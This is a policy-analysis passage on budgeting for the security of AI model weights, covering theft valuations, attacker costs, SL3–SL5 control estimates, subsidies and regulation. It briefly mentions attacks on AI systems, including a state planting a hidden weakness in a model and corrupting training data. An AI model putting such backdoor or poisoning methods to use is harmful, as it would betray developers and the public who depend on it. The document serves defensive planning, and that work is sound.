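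A minimum plus a percentage handles fixed costs best. Under the rule in the table, which is the $20 million program at half-yearly rates, Anthropic's security budget would have grown more slowly than its compute spending because the company had already paid for the basics. The same rule would give MiniMax about $21 million a year, nine times what it would get from a rule of 1% of compute spending. For protecting weights and training methods, the most useful of these rules is probably a minimum plus a share of research compute, with a separate budget for customer data that grows with revenue.

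The result still depends on two numbers that a company can't get from its accounts. If the minimum were $100 million instead of $20 million, a small developer's whole budget would change, while Anthropic's would rise much less in proportion. To choose the minimum, a board has to decide which attackers it wants to stop and find out what the necessary controls cost.

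## Budgets derived from the asset, the attacker or the required controls

A board can also base a security budget on the estimated cost of a theft, the amount an attacker could spend, or the total price of the controls the company needs, rather than on the company's accounts.

### What a theft would cost

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a developer's newly finished model, whose final training run cost $1 billion. That cost is realistic for the near future. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

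The table shows three ways to value the theft. The last column is 6% of the amount at stake, which is what the developer could reasonably spend each year on a program that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%.

| | Assumption | Amount at stake | Worth spending each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of retraining | The final training run | $1 billion | $60 million |
| Developer's lost profit | 3% of the $10 billion in profit expected from the model | $300 million | $18 million |
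| Harm to others | A 1% chance that the thief uses the model to cause $500 billion of damage | $5 billion | $300 million |

The cost of retraining is the easiest of these to find, but a developer whose model is stolen would not have to pay it, because the developer still has its own copy. It is a better estimate of what the thief saves, though probably too low, because the thief also skips the experiments that came before the final training run. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs used less than a tenth of research computing.

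The developer's lost profit depends on what the thief does with the model. A spy agency that uses it in secret takes no customers, so the loss could be close to zero. If its government gives the weights to a local company that undercuts the developer's prices, the loss could be far more than 3%.

Harm to others is the largest amount in the table and the least certain. The program is worth $30 million a year to the public if the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, and $3 billion a year if it is 10%. Accounting cannot narrow that range, so a board that uses this measure is mostly relying on its own judgment about how dangerous the model is.

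Past thefts offer little help in setting a budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks are little guide to what a state would do with a secret model. In the best-known formal model of security investment, published by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb in 2002, a company should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss. That limit depends on how spending reduces risk, and an AI developer would have to guess both the size of that effect and the expected loss.

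### What an attacker can spend

Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 standard against the strongest attacker RAND describes, one with a budget of up to $1 billion. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, mentions reports that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, cost about that much. Few countries could afford many such operations. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on its whole cyber program.

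The developer does not necessarily need $1 billion also, because some defenses cost much less than the attacks they defeat. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on the hardware limit that makes copying a two-terabyte file take about six months. A thief would have to stay undetected that long or find a way into the building, and either could cost far more than $5 million.

Other attacks are much cheaper than the defense. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Blocking unknown devices on 5,000 laptops at $100 each would cost $500,000, or nearly 2,800 times the price of the cable. RAND also lists 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. The defender has to consider all of them, even though an attacker needs only a combination that works.

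States can also spread the cost of their tools over many attacks. If an intelligence agency buys an unknown browser flaw for $500,000 and uses it against 20 targets, each use costs $25,000.

A developer can compare the attacker's costs with what he would gain. A theft is worth attempting if:

chance of success × value of the weights to the thief > cost of the operation

Suppose stealing a model's weights would save a state $1 billion in training costs, and the operation would cost $100 million. With a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is $500 million, so the state should go ahead. If better security lowers the chance to 5%, the expected gain falls to $50 million, and the state would do better to train its own model. That improvement in security could cost the developer $80 million or $800 million, depending on which weaknesses it has to fix.

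Brundage similarly suggests making weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. This gets harder as training costs rise. If the weights in the example were worth $3 billion, even a 5% chance of success would be worth $150 million, and the theft would again be profitable. A state that can't buy enough chips to train a comparable model might pay even more, though it would also need chips to run the stolen one.

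States don't always weigh costs this way, and some would spend $1 billion for prestige or to sabotage a rival. Knowing the attacker's resources is more useful for choosing a security level than for setting a budget. Nuclear sites use their design basis threat in the same way.

### Published estimates for SL3, SL4 and SL5

Once a board has chosen a security level, it can price the controls. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes separate devices for handling weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, regular sweeps for hidden devices, a security team with direct experience with state-backed hackers, and tests by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. SL4 adds hardware protection for monitoring logs, a ban on personal devices near the weights, and audits of the source code in the company's hardware.

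Nobody appears to have published an itemized cost or a full staffing plan for SL3, SL4 or SL5. The few figures that exist cover only part of a level or are guesses.

In 2025, Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security and security-adjacent tasks, which is the closest thing to a staffing estimate for SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this expectation vague and argues that Anthropic should set a measurable threshold for what the protections must achieve.

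Another part of RAND's SL3 benchmark is the future use of the US Defense Department's CMMC Level 3 controls. The department's cost estimate for a larger company, spread over five years, comes to about $8.3 million a year. The estimate leaves out most of what RAND recommends specifically for weights, such as interfaces that resist copying.

The only figure for SL5 as a share of a developer's budget comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, but said he didn't have "a super-calibrated estimate". For Anthropic, a third would have been about $1.2 billion in 2024, and about $23 billion a year at the rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. The same controls can't have become twenty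 times as expensive, so the guess is best applied only to 2024 budgets.

Ladish also said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people, with plans to double soon. He thought most developers were then between SL2 and SL3, so the team's size gives a rough idea of how large a team a young company needed to reach that range.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions in funding". That seems to include the data centers themselves, so only part of it would belong in a security budget. For example, if a $30 billion SL5 site would have cost $25 billion with ordinary protection, only the $5 billion difference is security spending.

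| Estimate | What it covers | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Its ASL-3 standard, close to SL3 | 5–10% of employees | Includes staff who do only some security work |
| Defense Department, 2023 | CMMC Level 3 controls, one part of SL3 | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year | Not designed for model weights |
| Ladish, 2024 | SL5 | About a third of the budget | A guess |
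| Nevo | Full-scale SL5 data centers | Tens of billions of dollars | Probably includes ordinary construction |

Estimates may improve once there are agreed standards, because suppliers can then quote prices for the same list of controls. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 standard for a workshop on data center security. In July it published draft recommendations for AI data centers, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

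### Adding up the controls

Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 in enough detail to show how a board could build such a budget. Their design keeps the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights are in enclaves within that network. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only tested and signed code. People reach the network from windowless, shielded rooms, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside.

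The table shows what part of this would cost a hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees, one data hall and three offices on the secure network. The intervals between background checks come from the standard, but the prices are invented.

| Control | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two cleared people in each of four areas around the clock | 40 employees at $320,000 | $12.8 million |
| Background checks | 200 people at $15,000 every 13 months, 1,800 at $2,000 every 18 months | $5.2 million |
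| Cabinets that block electromagnetic signals | 5,000 at an extra $30,000, replaced every five years | $30.0 million |
| Shielded and soundproof construction | $60 million, lasting ten years | $6.0 million |
| Testing code and screening incoming data | 60 engineers at $320,000 | $19.2 million |
| Outside attackers to test the defenses | Yearly contract | $10.0 million |
| Total | | $83.2 million |

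The total is incomplete because the first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a developer would also need the controls from the lower levels. The largest gap is the price of the chips. The standard requires processors that protect a model even if the computer around them has been compromised. Current commercial processors don't meet this requirement, so the developer can't get a price yet.

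Lower productivity could cost more than everything in the table. For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on computing, a 5% loss would cost $250 million. Training a model across several sites might be impossible, because the developer would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

A developer might also have to give up sales to reach SL5. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for customers at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing data centers that only run finished models. RAND says they can be built today with proven technologies, which is more optimistic than its 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible. But they would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.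 A developer that depends on millions of customers would still need ordinary data centers to serve them, and any weights in those centers would have less protection.

Even with these gaps, a list of controls is the most useful of the three ways to set a budget for a board, because it shows what each sum buys. If the board cuts $10 million, the security team can name the protection the company will lose. Having every control on the list still doesn't prove that the system is secure. RAND describes its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard, and a company could configure a control badly. The budget therefore also needs money for testing and for fixing the problems found.

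Building protections into a data center is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on input from 21 experts. Developers are signing contracts for new sites now, so a board that waits for a precise estimate may pay more.

### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

Suppose the program in the theft example costs $150 million a year. It saves the developer $18 million in expected profit, so the developer would turn it down. The public would want it to go ahead because it also prevents an expected $300 million of harm to others.

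Nevo gives a less extreme example, in which a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model and saves it for a war. The developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. IAPS adds that a breach can harm national security and even competitors, and concludes that private companies are likely to spend too little. Secrecy makes this worse, because a developer can avoid reputational damage if the public never hears of a theft. According to IAPS, OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no ties to a foreign government.

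Competition is a separate problem. A developer might be willing to spend the $150 million if its rivals did the same, but not if they would instead use the money to release a better model first. Nevo called this a race to the bottom, and Ladish compared it to the overuse of a common resource. Both thought developers would stop well short of SL5 if left alone, though Ladish believed commercial incentives might be enough for SL3 and, at some companies, SL4.

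### Proposals for public money, expertise and rules

In the example, a government could pay the developer $132 million a year to run the program. The developer would break even, and the public would still gain $168 million. In practice, the government would have to rely on the developer's own estimate of its costs, which the developer has reason to exaggerate.

Most proposals would have the government pay for shared work instead. Nevo wants the Defense or Energy Department to build small pilot data centers, then full-scale ones that the government owns and private partners help run, much like the national laboratories. Brundage suggests public research funding and tax credits for chip companies, as well as free software that shows developers how to let employees use a model without being able to copy it. IAPS proposes new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund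 hardware security work. With shared research, the government pays once and every developer can use the result.

Other proposals attach security conditions to benefits that developers already want. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a certain security level. *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank IFP, combines faster permits and financing for data centers with a federal partnership on security.

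Developers can't buy some of the security help they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Ladish argues that only a state can test defenses against another state, because a private testing company can't legally place spies among a developer's staff or tamper with its suppliers. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems four times a year, using unknown software flaws and physical break-ins, a test that a developer could hardly buy.

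A government could also require security and leave developers to pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first report their protections to the government, which would tighten the rules as models become more dangerous. Another RAND study describes several ways to organize this:

- The government enforces standards for developers of high-risk models.
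- The government authorizes developers that want to sell to federal agencies.
- An industry group certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, with more help from the government.

A binding rule would deal best with the race between domestic rivals, since none could save money by doing less. It wouldn't bind foreign developers, and it would burden small companies most because of its fixed costs. The federal authorization program would miss any developer that doesn't need government customers.

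Public funding has a different weakness. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand in mid-2026, so taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay for its security. Because the developer can afford it, the justification would have to be that it lacks sufficient reason to spend the money, and that supports a mandate at least as well as a subsidy. Subsidies make more sense for research that benefits the whole industry, and for protection that a company needs only because a state may attack it.

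Government involvement brings risks too. IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers often break into even high-security government systems, and Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the agency that handled security clearances. He also worries about bureaucracy, low public salaries and a government with exclusive control over a very powerful technology. He still favors a partnership because he doubts companies would reach SL5 without one.

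*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first and public-private partnerships sixth. The deterrence strategy would cost developers little if it worked. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias.

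### Whether a state attacker can be stopped

These proposals assume that developers need much better protection. IAPS writes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights. Nevo also criticized developers' promises. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security benchmark. These judgments predate the security work of 2026, and no outside body has publicly tested how much that work achieved.

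Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks developers can protect their weights, though he concedes that security is hard and that they probably can't protect most of their training methods. He disagrees with "security doomers", his term for people who accept this picture and conclude that spending more is pointless, because a determined state will get in anyway or because the necessary restrictions would slow research too much.

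He starts from the premise that the file is large and almost nobody needs to read it directly. Researchers and customers can send a model questions and get answers without being able to copy it. A data center could therefore let approved kinds of traffic through at a limited rate and block everything else. Brundage points out that companies already protect the secret keys that secure internet traffic in a similar way. They routinely keep those keys from being stolen even though the keys are in constant use.

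The comparison with keys is encouraging but incomplete. A key fits on a small, specialized chip that does one simple job, while a frontier model needs many processors and complicated software that engineers change all the time, which gives an attacker more possible ways in. Brundage says that the available hardware protections don't yet scale to full-size models and that experts haven't tested them enough. His case is strongest for a few especially valuable models that a developer could isolate if it accepted some inconvenience. He doesn't show that a developer can give the same protection to everything it sells.

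Security spending can be worthwhile even if it only delays theft. If better protection lowers a state's yearly chance of stealing a model's weights from 50% to 25%, the developer can expect to keep them for four years on average instead of two. By then the model may be too old to be worth stealing.

### Whether better security intensifies competition

Another objection is that better security could be dangerous. A country that knows it can't steal its rival's models may put more money into training its own. Companies may also invest more when they are confident of keeping the results, so better security could speed up AI development on both sides.

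The threat of sabotage also complicates setting these budgets. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could deter one another from racing towards superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. If they are right, a data center that nobody can sabotage weakens the deterrent, and a rival state might attack the data center before it is finished.

A good argument on the other side is that a developer that fears theft can't count on its lead, so it has less reason to pause for safety work. Suppose it is six months ahead and wants to use three of them for testing. If a rival steals its weights, the lead disappears and it may feel it has no time to test. If the weights are secure, it can finish testing and still be three months ahead. Thiergart adds that countries have more reason to sabotage each other when they are nearly level, and theft is one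 way for the country that is behind to catch up.

Which effect is larger depends on whether the leading developer uses its lead to slow down. I find the case for protecting weights stronger, because someone who steals a dangerous model has already chosen to ignore the rules and can remove its safety training. But a government that pays for the protection could reasonably ask for something in return, such as outside safety tests before a developer trains its next model.

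### When money isn't the limit

A larger budget buys little extra security if the developer can't hire the people it needs. Suppose 300 specialists know how to defend against state hackers, and three developers each want 150 of them. If all three raise their pay offers by half, the specialists earn more, but the developers are still 150 people short. Training engineers from related fields would help, but it would take more than a few months.

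Brundage thinks AI developers can't require security clearances for everyone, because many of their most important researchers aren't US citizens. Thiergart thinks the clearance process is too slow for the industry. The SL5 standard offers a private substitute that uses disclosure forms and interviews, but describes it as probably not enough without government help.

Hardware takes even longer because chip companies must design security features in before they finalize a chip. A developer that orders those features today may wait years for them. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Spending $20 million early on design and testing could be worth more than spending $200 million after the chips are in production.

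Some controls still need research. Nobody knows how to reliably detect training data that a capable attacker has altered to corrupt a model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank FAI, warns that monitoring tools that work in ordinary offices may not handle an AI data center's data traffic. Security teams may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because they would lose computing time. More money for monitoring won't solve that unless management has agreed in advance who may stop a training run.

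Slower research is the limit that money does least to relieve. Brundage considers it the main drawback of security, well ahead of the expense of staff and equipment, and thinks no company would accept a measure that halved its speed while its closest competitor was only months behind. A developer can spend part of its budget on making secure work easier, such as through faster approvals and better tools inside the isolated network. If an approval takes five minutes instead of two hours, researchers have less reason to look for a way around it.
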